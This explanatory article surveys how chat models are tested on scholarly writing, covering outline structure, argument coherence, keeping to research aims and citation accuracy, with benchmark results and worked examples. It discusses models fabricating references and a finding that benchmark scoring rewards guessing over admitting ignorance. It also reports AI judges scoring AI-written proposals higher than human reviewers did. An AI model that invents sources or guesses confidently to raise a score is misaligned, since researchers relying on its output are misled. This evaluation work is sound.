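# Evaluating general-purpose AI chat models on scholarly writing: coherence, research aims and citations

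## What does a test of a chat model on scholarly writing consist of?

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are commercial products that run on LLMs. Researchers use them to outline papers, structure arguments, draft proposals and literature reviews, and supply references. To test a model on this work, evaluators give it a writing task and grade the text it produces. Grading is difficult because a research proposal has no single right answer and because a fluent text can cite works that do not exist.

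### How a model writes, and how it invents a reference

The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The probabilities reflect patterns in the training text. If that text repeats a fact often enough, the likely continuation is also the true one. *Language Models* (2023), an introduction for general readers, gives the example of a sentence about the year the Second Continental Congress signed the Declaration of Independence, which a model can finish with "1776". When the training text contains little about a subject, the model still produces a likely continuation, which may be false.

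References are prone to fabrication because their form is so regular. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for papers on RFM analysis, a marketing method that sorts customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. One result was a nonexistent 2010 article with four authors, a journal, and volume, issue and page numbers. Some of the surnames, the journal's name and the first part of the title come from real publications, and the rest is invented. Niimi also found that references are more accurate when the real paper has more citations, a rough stand-in for how often it appears in training text. GPT-4.1 reproduced records almost word for word only above about 1,200 citations. It got titles and first authors right at lower citation counts than journals and volume numbers.

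Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a statistical reason. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. After its initial training, a model's error rate on these facts should be at least the share of them that appear only once in the training data. For example, if a fifth of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Page numbers are presumably not much easier to learn. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. A request for references creates much the same pressure to guess. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), ten commercial models gave no formal citations in 3,030 responses to prompts that did not ask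 for them.

With web search, the system fetches relevant passages and places them in the model's context, the text available to it as it writes, so that the answer can rest on identifiable sources and not on memory alone, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes. But Kalai and colleagues point out that the incentive to guess remains whenever the search finds nothing useful. A model can also misread a real page or cite it for the wrong sentence.

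### The writing tasks

Published tests cover five kinds of work.

- Outlining. In *Meow* (2025), a model writes outlines for 100 recent survey articles, and the test compares them with the outlines of the human authors.
- Structuring an argument. This tends to be one dimension of a larger test. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LitReview Arena*, had researchers compare two anonymous drafts of a literature review and vote separately on structure, which the paper calls "an argument about what the field is".
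- Drafting a proposal. Liu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *FundingClaw*, generated grant proposals on ten computing topics, using the templates of funding agencies in China, the United States, Europe and Japan. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, asked for something shorter, a research plan that meets a stated goal and its constraints.
- Writing a literature review. Tang, Duan and Cai (2025), in *Large Language Models for Automated Literature Review*, gave models the title, keywords and abstract of a published review and asked for about 1,000 words with ten citations.
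- Supplying or formatting references. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), models list references from memory on 50 computer science topics in eight citation styles. Each reference has five fields: title, authors, venue, year and DOI, the permanent identifier of a publication.

### The five parts of a test

Every test needs a research brief, a model with its settings, an output, a criterion and a grader.

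> Title: Street trees and summer heat in mid-sized cities
>
> Background: Many cities plant trees to cool their streets. Most measurements come from a few large capitals, and it is unclear who benefits.
>
> Aims: (1) Estimate how much street trees lower afternoon air temperature. (2) Find out whether poorer districts get less of this cooling.

The model might be a named version of Claude on a paid plan, with web search off and one attempt to write a 600-word outline. The criterion could be whether each aim has a section that can answer it, and the graders could be two urban climate researchers who do not know which product wrote which outline. A language model could grade the outlines instead, though these "LLM judges" often disagree with experts.

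Changing any one of these parts can change the result. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) reports all five for a test on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. The brief was 102 articles and a fixed prompt asking for a critical synthesis on ten themes. It went to NotebookLM (running Gemini 3.5), Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) and Claude Code (Claude Opus 5), each on its provider's entry-level paid plan. Two experts rated every theme from 1 to 5 on writing quality, depth, veracity, insight and usefulness, without knowing which tool had written what.

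One expert, who was lead author on a human-written review of the same articles, gave Claude an average of 4.32 and Codex 3.34. The other gave them 2.82 and 2.92. Both experts graded identical texts, so the choice of grader alone changed Claude's score by 1.5 points and reversed the ranking of the two tools. Settings mattered as much in a separate task, where the tools had to find the 102 articles themselves. Codex found 42 without a university library login and 82 with one, so the lower count reflects paywalls as much as Codex's ability.

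### Three criteria

Coherence is how well the parts of an outline or text follow from one another and form one argument. Faithfulness to research aims is how well the text addresses the aims in the brief without dropping, changing or adding any. Citation quality is whether the references are real and correct, and whether they support the text's claims.

A text can do well on one of these and badly on another. For the brief on street trees, a model might return an outline that explains why streets heat up, how shade and evaporation cool them, how to measure the effect, and how much a city would save on air conditioning. The outline is coherent because each section follows from the one before, but it omits the second aim (poorer districts) and adds one that wasn't in the brief (savings).

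Another text might cite three real articles with every detail correct. The first found that trees cool streets, the second that residents like them, and the third that planting budgets have grown. The text then concludes that poorer districts get less cooling. Each citation supports its own sentence, but the conclusion is unsupported because none of the articles compares districts. A third text might cover both aims in good order, but with half the entries in its bibliography made up.

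In real tests, too, a text can score well on other measures and still have many incorrect references. Ren and Wang (2025), in *Assisting Research Proposal Writing with Large Language Models*, had ChatGPT-4o write six proposals on topics in education. Three grading programs gave the proposals average marks between 81 and 87 out of 100, while the share of correct references ranged from 39% to 100%. The proposal with 39% tied for the highest mark. The sample is small, and two of the three programs mainly assess language, but larger tests have shown the same pattern. Tang and colleagues found that the August 2025 version of GPT-5, without web search, covered 80.8% of the key points in human-written reviews, but only 26.4% of its references passed a check against a scholarly database.

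A system that searches the web can still score well on report quality and cite badly. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, examined the web addresses that ten systems cited. Deep research agents search and read over many steps before writing a long report. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, had a top score for report quality but also the highest share of addresses that probably never existed. Conversely, in the votes that Zhao and colleagues collected, GPT-5.2 came close to human authors on supporting its claims with relevant citations (a rating of 1,537 against 1,566, on a scale like the one for chess players) but fell well short of them on structure (1,322 against 1,503).

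Several benchmarks report separate scores for different qualities. *SurveyEval* (2025) separates outline coherence from reference accuracy, and *PaperGym* (2026) ranks research plans on alignment with the goal separately from scientific soundness and quality of execution.

### Four questions to ask of a citation

"Citation quality" is still too broad a category. If the outline on street trees contains the sentence "Street trees lower afternoon air temperature by two degrees" and cites a 2019 article for it, a checker must find out four things.

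1. Does the work exist? If it does not, this is a fabricated reference. Looking at the parts one at a time will not expose it. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026), the fakes include real-sounding surnames from the right field and plausible venues, and only the combination fails to match any publication.
2. Are its details right? The article may be real while the year, an author or the DOI is wrong. That is a metadata error, which *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) treats as a distinct failure.
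3. Does it support the sentence? The article may have measured the temperature of the pavement and not of the air. Support also comes in degrees: *TVIR* (2026) awards 1 for a supported statement, 0.5 for a partially supported one and 0 for an unsupported one.
4. Does the whole text claim more than its sources allow? Three articles from hot, dry cities may each support the sentence that cites them. If the text goes on to conclude that street trees cool mid-sized cities everywhere, it is overclaiming.

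The last question needs its own definition because checking sentences one at a time will not answer it. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) defines "smoothing" by three conditions. The claim must be a conclusion from aggregated evidence, some of the evidence must support at least part of it, and the conclusion as a whole must be stronger or broader than the body of evidence warrants. The second condition distinguishes smoothing from invention and also makes smoothing hard to spot, since a reader who checks one citation may well find support there.

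Some of these questions take more work to answer than others. A search of scholarly databases will usually show whether a work exists and whether its details are right. The verifier (the person or program that decides whether a source supports a claim) has to read the source to judge support, and has to weigh all the cited sources together to judge overclaiming.

Many papers use "hallucinated citation" for failures on either of the first two questions, and the choice of definition can affect the reported rate more than the choice of model does. Of the 100 references that Niimi collected from GPT-4.1, 15 were fully correct, 68 belonged to real papers but had wrong details, and 17 matched no existing work. The hallucination rate is 17% if the term covers only works that do not exist, and 85% if it also covers wrong details.

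### Comparing with a human text, or scoring against a rubric

One way to score a model's output is to compare it with a reference text, meaning a human-written answer to the same task. The simplest measures, such as the ROUGE family, score the overlap in words, word pairs or longer sequences. Key point recall measures content more directly. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 extract ten key points from each human review, and GPT-4o then judged how many of them the generated review contained. For outlines, *Meow* uses tree edit distance, which treats headings and subheadings as a tree and measures how much editing would turn one tree into the other. If the generated outline lacks one heading and otherwise matches the reference, the distance is 1.

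These measures are easy to run and repeat, but they can contradict one another. Among the five models that Tang and colleagues first tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet covered the most key points (62.3%) but had the lowest score on ROUGE-L, the ROUGE variant based on long shared word sequences. Llama 3.2 3B, a far smaller model, covered only 29.1% of the key points but scored higher on ROUGE-L, so similar wording is evidently a poor guide to whether two texts make the same points.

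A deeper objection is that a good answer need not resemble the human one. Liu and colleagues argue that the topic of a grant proposal does not determine what a competitive proposal looks like, so no fixed text can serve as the standard. Most submitted proposals are also confidential, so few are available for comparison.

The alternative is a rubric, a written list of criteria with a description of what earns each score. For the street-tree brief, one item might read "The outline includes a comparison of cooling between richer and poorer districts: 1 point if it names the data it would use, half a point if it does not." Two quite different outlines can both earn the point. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) argues that rubrics turn implicit judgments of quality into explicit standards that different evaluators can apply in the same way.

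Goel and colleagues used ten items per brief and scored each plan by the share of items it satisfied. In one brief, the task is to improve the documentation that language models rely on when they use software tools, with a method that is fully automatic and scales to many tools. About half the items check stated requirements like these, and the rest check features that the brief does not mention, such as a rule for when to stop revising.

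A language model wrote those items from the published paper behind each brief. A rubric that rewards the features of one published solution can act as a reference text, and a sound plan that solves the problem differently may lose points. However, machine learning experts approved 84% of the items, so the problem may be modest in this case.

Adding up the items can also hide poor citations. The rubric that Liu and colleagues wrote for China's main science funding agency has 78 items worth up to one point each, with 10 points for citation credibility and 6 for internal consistency. A proposal could lose every point for its citations and still score 68 out of 78.

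## How can the structure of an outline and the coherence of an argument be scored?

Evaluators score an outline either by measuring how much it differs from a human-written outline for the same paper or by grading it against a rubric. Both methods assess headings, so to judge whether the argument under them holds, evaluators also have to identify its claims and check what supports each one.

### Comparing an outline with a human one

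Tree edit distance is the smallest number of headings that a program has to add, remove or rename to turn one outline into the other. Long outlines leave more room for differences than short ones, so *Meow* divides the distance by the size of the larger tree:

> similarity = 1 − (number of edits ÷ number of headings in the larger tree)

Suppose a researcher's outline for the street-tree paper has ten headings and a chat model's has eight. The model left out three of the researcher's headings (humidity, night-time temperatures and district income) and added one on air-conditioning bills. Four edits turn one outline into the other, so the similarity is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. *Meow* reports distance instead, where 0 means identical trees, so this example would presumably score 0.4.

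Every heading counts the same. Omitting either the section on district income or the one on humidity adds one edit, although the paper cannot meet its second aim without the section on income.

*Meow* does not specify when two headings match. If the program required identical wording, "Previous studies" in place of "Related work" would count as an edit. If it ignored wording, an outline on street trees and one on tax law could have a distance of zero. Most distances in the paper are between 0.4 and 0.6. That seems low if the wording must be identical, since two writers rarely choose the same headings, so the measure may mostly reflect the shape of the tree.

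*DeepSurvey-Bench* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compares the meaning of headings and ignores their arrangement. Its measure, heading soft recall, is the share of the human outline's content that the generated headings cover. A program estimates how similar each pair of headings is. Each heading then counts as 1 divided by the sum of its similarities to all the headings in its list, including itself. A heading unlike any other counts as 1, and two headings with the same meaning count as half each, so repeating a heading doesn't raise the score.

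For example, suppose a human outline has the headings "Cooling by shade" and "District income", and a generated one has "How shade lowers temperature" and "Air-conditioning bills". Each outline counts as 2 headings. When they are combined, the two headings on shade count as one, so the total is 3. The overlap is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, and the recall is 1/2.

Zhang and colleagues ran three survey-writing systems on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, and all nine combinations had a recall between 63% and 65.5%. *SurveyGen* (Bao, Nayeem and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter rule, counting a section only if its similarity to a human section passes a threshold. Six models wrote reviews on 120 topics in biology, medicine, psychology and computer science without any search. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest overlap, at 14.9%, and GPT-4.1 had 11.0%. A search method that favours influential papers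 raised Claude's figure to 24.8%. The two papers differ in their models and topics, but the matching rule probably explains much of the gap between 15% and 65%, so neither percentage means much without the rule used to calculate it.

A good outline need not resemble the human one, which is a more basic problem and affects any comparison with a reference text. A review of street trees arranged by mechanism (shade, evaporation, wind) would score badly against an equally good one arranged by climate. It would help to know how much two experts' outlines for the same paper usually differ, because a model's distance of 0.5 is unremarkable if the experts' distance is the same. *Meow* gives human outlines a distance of 0, but only because it compares each one with itself.

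Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *SGSimEval*, try to avoid punishing good outlines for being different. A language model rates both outlines for quality, and the final score is a weighted average:

> final score = s × (human outline's rating) + (1 − s) × (generated outline's rating)

Here s is the similarity between the two outlines, from 0 to 1. Suppose the human outline is rated 4 out of 5. An excellent but unusual outline, with a rating of 5 and a similarity of 0.2, scores 4.8 and so keeps most of its advantage. But a poor outline with a rating of 2 and a similarity of 0.8 rises to 3.6 because it resembles the human one.

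### Grading an outline with a rubric

*Meow* also had an LLM judge grade the outlines, from 0 to 10 on each of five criteria:

- Order: the outline follows a conventional arrangement, so that readers can find things quickly.
- Proportion: important and complex topics get more space than minor ones.
- Separation: sections at the same level do not overlap.
- Depth: sections build on one another, for instance from cause to effect or from theory to application.
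- Titles: headings are short but still descriptive.

The results date from September 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 Nano were the smallest models in their families, so the companies' main products might have done better even then.

| | Human outlines | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 7.80 | 8.01 | 8.09 | 6.99 |
| Proportion | 7.21 | 5.68 | 5.31 | 5.66 |
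| Separation | 7.93 | 8.18 | 8.15 | 6.19 |
| Depth | 6.00 | 5.84 | 5.75 | 5.04 |
| Titles | 8.29 | 8.72 | 8.85 | 7.84 |
| Total (out of 50) | 37.23 | 36.43 | 36.15 | 31.72 |
| Distance from human outline | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

Gemini came within a point of the human total and trailed only because of proportion. Without that criterion, it would lead by 30.75 to 30.02. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 also trailed humans most on proportion, where DeepSeek-V3 scored only 4.17, while GPT-5 Nano trailed slightly more on separation. An outline has no paragraphs, so "space" here presumably means the number of subheadings. To get the proportions right, a writer has to know which parts of a subject are difficult or contested, and the headings alone do not show that.

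The two methods rank these three models in opposite orders. GPT-5 Nano's outlines were the closest to the human ones in structure but had the lowest total from the judge, while Gemini's were the furthest away and had the highest. The measures still seem somewhat related. When *Meow* trained a small model to produce trees more like the human ones, the judge's total rose from 35.10 to 36.79, although the mark for proportion fell.

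A rubric can also favour familiar structures. *Meow* gives the structure of experimental articles (introduction, methods, results and discussion) as its example of a conventional order. That order suits survey articles poorly, and a survey could lose marks for using a different but sensible one.

Zhang and colleagues grade logical coherence separately, on a five-point scale:

1. The topics come in random order, with major gaps.
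2. There is some attempt at order, but with frequent abrupt shifts.
3. Most topics follow a general sequence, though some steps are weak or forced.
4. The ideas flow clearly, and a few small changes would help.
5. Every topic leads naturally to the next, and no change is necessary.

Two similar scales cover the hierarchy of topics and how well the outline would guide someone writing the paper. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4 judged the outlines, and each score is the average of their ratings. On coherence, the nine combinations of system and model scored between 3.98 and 4.20, while human outlines scored 4.76. The scale separates human outlines from generated ones but hardly separates the generated ones from each other. Most generated outlines score near 4, where an outline misses full marks only because the judge can still think of a small improvement.

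Other scales can't distinguish between systems that reach the maximum score. Shi, Kou and colleagues (2025), in *SCISAGE*, graded surveys on 46 computer science topics for how well neighbouring sections connect. Two of the three systems scored 100 out of 100, and the paper describes the measure as saturated. A second score, for the whole document, did separate the systems (80.4, 78.6 and 65.3), but it averages structure with conceptual depth and critical thinking, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean poor coherence. Qwen3-32B both wrote the surveys and graded them.

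A judge may find a narrower question easier to answer. In *SGSimEval*, the judge decides what share of each heading's subheadings follow logically from it, and the score is the average of these shares, with more weight given to the upper levels. Suppose that an outline has three levels. Three of its four sections follow from the title (0.75, with a weight of 1), and in the only section with subsections, one of the two follows (0.5, with a weight of 2/3). The score is (0.75 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3) ÷ (1 + 2/3), or 65%. Human outlines scored 91% on this measure, and four of the five survey-writing systems scored between 94% and 98%. The score doesn't depend on the order of the sections, so reversing them would not change it.

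Grading an outline before anyone has written the paper may also be premature. *AgentCPM-Report* (2026) argues that writers discover gaps and connections as they draft, so a fixed outline limits how insightful the result can be. In a comparison using Qwen3-235B, reports scored 50.7 when the model revised its outline while drafting and 49.9 when it kept to a fixed one. The difference is small, but it suggests that the first outline may not be the best one to judge.

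### Do these scores match what experts think?

There is little evidence that model judges' scores for outlines match expert ratings. *Meow* does not name its judge model and reports no expert ratings. Guo and colleagues describe their results as consistent with human preferences, but they checked this using votes from three Qwen language models. These models preferred the generated outline to the human one in 44% to 73% of comparisons, depending on the system. Guo and colleagues leave direct comparison with experts to future work.

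Zhang and colleagues had two doctoral students and an experienced researcher grade 40 generated surveys. Their agreement with the LLM judges was above 0.8 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1. But they graded the surveys' academic value, such as whether a survey identifies research gaps, and not the outlines. Outline quality had a correlation of only 0.24 with academic value, and with 40 surveys, a correlation that weak could easily be due to chance.

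The expert comparison in *SCISAGE* covers whole surveys on ten topics, but the paper reports conflicting outcomes. According to the abstract, the system won three comparisons against human authors and lost seven, whereas the introduction reports that experts preferred the system on seven of the ten.

The researchers who voted in *LitReview Arena* put GPT-5.2 well below human authors on structure, but LLM judges have rated generated outlines about as highly as human ones. Part of the difference may arise because the voters read full drafts while the judges saw only headings. Experts also disagree with one another about structure. *STRUCTSURVEY* (2026) notes that an LLM judge's scores are hard to reproduce and can change with the wording of its prompt and the choice of model.

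### From headings to arguments

Early programs measured coherence from the words in a text. In 1998 Peter Foltz, Walter Kintsch and Thomas Landauer scored texts by how similar in meaning each sentence was to the next. Regina Barzilay and Mirella Lapata's "entity grid" (2005) tracked which people and things each sentence mentioned, and in what grammatical role, because a coherent text tends to keep returning to the same ones. A common test of these programs was whether they could tell an original text from a copy with its sentences shuffled. Chat models rarely write anything that disordered, so passing this test shows little about whether a program can judge their writing.

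Their failures are more likely to look like this:

> On hot afternoons, streets with more trees are cooler. Poorer districts have fewer street trees than richer ones, so they get less of this cooling. New trees would therefore lower temperatures most in poorer districts.

Each sentence picks up something from the one before, and the passage reads smoothly. But the conclusion does not follow. To see why, it helps to write out the claims and draw an arrow from each one to whatever it supports. Yue, Di and colleagues (2026), in *EduResearchBench*, provide a prompt for making such a map, with a mark wherever support is weak or missing. For this passage it might read:

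- A1: Streets with more trees are cooler.
- A2: Poorer districts have fewer street trees.
- A3: Poorer districts get less cooling. (A1 and A2 → A3)
- A4: New trees would lower temperatures most in poorer districts. (A3 → A4, missing support)

A3 follows from A1 and A2, at least if the districts are otherwise alike. A4 also depends on an unstated claim, that a new tree cools a street with few trees more than it cools a street with many. If the paper reports six pages earlier that trees cool a street very little until their crowns meet overhead, that claim looks false, and the paper comes close to contradicting itself. Someone checking only the transitions would miss this because the two passages are far apart.

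The rest of the prompt calls for a list of gaps, each with its location, why it is a problem and a possible fix. It also calls for a verdict on whether each section serves its purpose, such as whether the conclusion answers the research question.

In *EduResearchBench*, the model under test reviews someone else's paper. Two LLM judges grade the review, partly on whether it identified the claims correctly and whether the gaps it reported are real. On the Chinese-language reviewing tasks, which cover language quality as well as logic, GPT-5 averaged 4.50 out of 5 from one judge (Doubao Seed 1.6) and 3.55 from the other (DeepSeek-V3.2). Five experts also compared answers from GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash on 100 tasks from across the benchmark, but *EduResearchBench* does not report which they preferred. The map is a sensible way to inspect an argument, but these results don't establish how well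 a model can draw the map.

*LogicTree* (2026), a writing tool, checks the flow of the text and the argument separately. To check flow, it tests whether each part continues the topic of the part before. To check the argument, it gives passages roles adapted from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of reasoning. Evidence is a fact that someone can verify independently, and analysis explains why the evidence supports the claim. A strong claim with evidence but no analysis gets an error, and a strong claim with no stated limitation gets a warning. A4 has a similar flaw, because nothing explains the step from less cooling now to more benefit later. But this check would probably miss it, because the tool identifies strong claims by words such as "must", "all" and "essential", and A4 contains none of them.

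*ReasFlow* (2026), a system for research in applied mathematics, has a rubric that scores coherence and argumentation separately, each out of ten. Coherence covers the flow between sections and whether the body contains what the abstract describes. Argumentation covers whether each core claim has a motivation, an explicit statement, evidence and closure. The passage on trees could score high on coherence and low on argumentation, and averaging the two scores would hide the weak argumentation.

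### How well models find claims and the links between them

Models seem good at extracting what a text contains. In *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026), two annotators checked argument maps that a program had drawn from texts. On a scale from 1 to 3, they gave the maps 2.96 for including all the major claims and premises, and 2.92 for adding nothing that wasn't in the text. But even a map that matches the text perfectly can leave a bad argument looking sound if nobody marks the missing links.

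Judging the links between claims and evidence appears to be harder. Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona (2026), in *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic*, tested OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both now old models, on several parts of scientific argument. o3 was right 96% of the time when picking out the testable claims in grant abstracts. Given a claim and a piece of relevant evidence, it correctly told support from refutation in 86% of cases. It was 99% accurate at deciding whether a sentence was evidence for a claim at all, but about 98% of the pairs were unrelated, so always answering "unrelated" would have been nearly as accurate. On F1, a measure that gives credit for finding the rare cases, o3 scored only 49.8 out of 100.

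Both models did worst on a task about peer review, where they had to decide whether a sentence in an author's reply agreed with the reviewer, disputed the point or did neither. o3 was right 49.5% of the time and Gemini 32.5%, while guessing among the three answers would be right about a third of the time. If newer models still have this weakness, an evaluator can probably trust a model's list of claims more than the links it draws between them, and should spend the time checking those links.

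The paper also concludes that models can reorganise existing arguments but cannot construct new ones. The evidence for this is weaker, because it is based on how closely the models' replies to reviewers resemble the authors' own, and a reply can be good without resembling those.

For long documents, the most thorough test is by Zhao, Huan and colleagues (2026), in *ReportLogic*. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Max wrote research reports from web sources, and three trained experts compared the reports in pairs, with a majority vote deciding each result. The rubric has eight dimensions at three levels:

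- The whole report: whether it takes a clear position on the question, whether each section contributes to it, and whether definitions and figures stay consistent.
- The flow of ideas: whether new concepts get an introduction before the report relies on them, and whether each step leads to the next.
- The support for conclusions: whether the evidence is sufficient and relevant, whether the report explains how the evidence leads to the conclusion, and whether it states limits and alternatives.

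These descriptions are still too general to apply consistently, because how much evidence is enough depends on the question. For each pair of reports, Claude Sonnet 4.5 therefore turned each dimension into a specific question, with pointers to the relevant passages and examples of good and bad answers. The experts judged only the internal logic, so a report could do well even if its facts were false.

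The team then trained its own judge model for this task, which agreed with the experts more often than ordinary LLM judges did. The ordinary judges were easy to mislead in tests with altered reports. Longer text often swayed them, and judges that reasoned at length before answering could miss a broken link between a claim and its support.

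## How can one tell whether a text keeps to its research aims?

Evaluators can list the aims in the brief and find the parts of the text that serve each one. Few published tests do this. Most grade a proposal's general quality, sometimes with one criterion for whether the methods suit the goal. A well-argued text can therefore score highly even if it answers a different question from the one in the brief.

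### How a draft departs from its brief

The brief on street trees has two aims: to estimate how much the trees lower afternoon air temperature, and to find out whether poorer districts get less of this cooling. A draft could depart from them in at least five ways.

- It omits an aim. No section compares districts.
- It replaces an aim with an easier one. The draft counts the trees in each district, which is simpler than measuring how much they cool it.
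- It widens the scope. The brief concerns street trees in mid-sized cities, but the draft also covers parks, green roofs and capitals.
- It adds an aim. One section estimates savings on air conditioning.
- It proposes a method that can't answer the question. Satellite images show the temperature of roofs and pavements, while the first aim concerns the air.

Readers can often spot omissions and additions from the headings. A replaced aim is harder to spot because the draft may still use the brief's wording. Only a reader who knows something about measuring heat will object to the satellite images.

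Some departures are worse than others. *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) grades proposals from 0 to 4 on how closely they keep to the research question. A proposal gets 4 if it answers the question exactly as stated, and 3 if it keeps the main variables but changes the sample, setting, timeline or scope. It gets 2 if it replaces a main variable, 1 if it barely touches the question and 0 if it answers another one. Studying capitals would presumably earn a 3, and counting trees instead of measuring cooling a 2. Unnecessary additions have their own scale, since a proposal can answer the question in full and still contain a lot that nobody asked for.

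### Tracing the aims through a draft

A checker can look for all five departures with the same procedure:

1. Number the aims in the brief, and split any that contain two.
2. For each aim, write down the question it asks, a method that could answer it and the evidence that the method would produce.
3. Count an aim as covered only if the draft has a suitable method and says what evidence it will collect. Repeating the aim in the introduction is not enough.
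4. Go through the draft section by section and note which aim each one serves. An introduction can serve all of them.

Suppose the street-tree brief had two more aims, on the age of the trees and on the water they need. The second step might produce this table:

| Aim | Question | Method | Planned evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cooling | How much cooler is the air on streets with trees? | Sensors on similar streets with and without trees | Afternoon air temperatures over one summer |
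| 2. Districts | Do poorer districts get less of this cooling? | The same measurements in richer and poorer districts | Cooling in each district, with household incomes |
| 3. Age | Do old trees cool more than young ones? | Comparison of streets planted in different decades | Air temperatures and planting records |
| 4. Water | How much water do the trees need in a dry summer? | Soil sensors and watering records | Litres per tree per week |

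A chat model then returns a draft with ten sections. Seven of them each address one of the four aims, covering the cooling, the age of the trees and the water, but none compares districts. The other three sections, on air-conditioning bills, nesting birds and the history of city parks, don't address any of the aims.

> aims covered = 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75
>
> sections traceable to an aim = 7 ÷ 10 = 0.70

One can check whether a text keeps to its research aims by measuring the share of aims it covers and the share of its sections that can be traced to an aim. Both scores are necessary because each misses a fault that the other catches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a text has four aims. A draft with ten sections, all on the first aim, would score 0.25 for aims covered and 1.00 for traceable sections. A draft that covers all four aims in eight sections and then adds twelve on other subjects would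 score 1.00 and 0.40. Averaging would give these drafts similar scores, 0.63 and 0.70, even though the first leaves out three aims and the second has too much unrelated material.

The counts give every aim equal weight, although comparing districts may be the main reason for the study. They also depend on the checker's judgment in the third step. A lenient checker who accepts the satellite images would count the first aim as covered.

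### Eight briefs and 32 proposals

In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026) had researchers and chat models write proposals from the same eight briefs. Each brief had a title, a paragraph of background and a paragraph on the goal. For each one, a graduate student or postdoc who works on the topic wrote a proposal without AI, and a student from outside the field gave the brief to ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. This produced 8 human and 24 AI proposals.

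All 32 proposals followed a one-page template, with the title, one sentence each on the background and the goal, and a plan of up to five steps in under 300 words. ChatGPT corrected typing and grammar mistakes in the human proposals so that the mistakes would not reveal the authors.

Four faculty members and senior postdocs, who also co-wrote the study, graded the proposals without knowing who had written them. They scored four aspects of each proposal from 1 to 5 and guessed whether the author was human. Two newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5, did the same. Each cell in the table shows the average for human proposals, followed by the average for AI proposals.

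| Aspect | Human reviewers | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT Pro 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity and structure | 3.69 / 3.77 | 3.75 / 4.88 | 3.75 / 4.96 |
| Fit of methods to the goal | 3.72 / 3.46 | 4.13 / 4.71 | 3.75 / 4.50 |
| Resources and tools | 3.38 / 3.55 | 3.13 / 4.34 | 3.25 / 4.38 |
| Feasibility, timeline and risks | 3.31 / 3.24 | 3.38 / 3.96 | 3.13 / 3.80 |
| Overall | 3.52 / 3.51 | 3.59 / 4.47 | 3.47 / 4.41 |

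The human reviewers saw no overall difference, while both AI reviewers scored the AI proposals about a point higher. The gap was widest on clarity and resources. It remained when a model scored the proposals before guessing who wrote them. The AI reviewers may have rewarded the tidy five-phase plans and long lists of tools that they also named as signs of AI authorship.

Of the aspects rated, only the fit of the methods to the goal directly concerns faithfulness to the research aims. On this aspect, the human reviewers gave the human proposals 3.72, DeepSeek 3.69, Claude 3.50 and ChatGPT 3.19. Scores varied by half a point or more between projects, so with eight projects this order could easily be due to chance. The two AI reviewers disagreed sharply with the human reviewers about ChatGPT. Both gave its methods 4.75, the highest mark from one and tied for the highest from the other.

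The human averages are not very reliable either. Liu and colleagues report that the four reviewers often disagreed, but give no figure for how much the scores differed. When the reviewers guessed whether a human or an AI had written a text, they were right between 59% and 88% of the time, and a text that looked human to one could look like AI to another.

Despite the near-tie, results also differed widely between projects. The human reviewers preferred the human proposal in five of the eight projects, and the AI proposals did best where the human plan was thin. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of −0.95 between the human proposal's score and the AI proposals' lead over it. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the lead is the AI score minus the human score. A low human score therefore increases the lead automatically, even if the AI proposals are no better than usual.

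The study has other limits. The proposals were far shorter than a real application, each model had only one attempt, and no one refined the output. The students used whichever version was available between June and September 2025, typically GPT-4o or one of OpenAI's reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4, and DeepSeek-V3 or R1. Because the versions varied, the results reflect the models available in that period more than any particular one.

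It is also unclear whether the reviewers compared the methods with the goal in the original brief or with the proposal's own summary of it. Liu and colleagues describe giving reviewers the proposals and the rubric, but do not mention the briefs. Under the rubric, reviewers judge whether the methods suit the goal, not whether they cover all of it. If a proposal narrowed the goal in its one-sentence summary, its methods could fit that summary perfectly and still miss part of the original goal.

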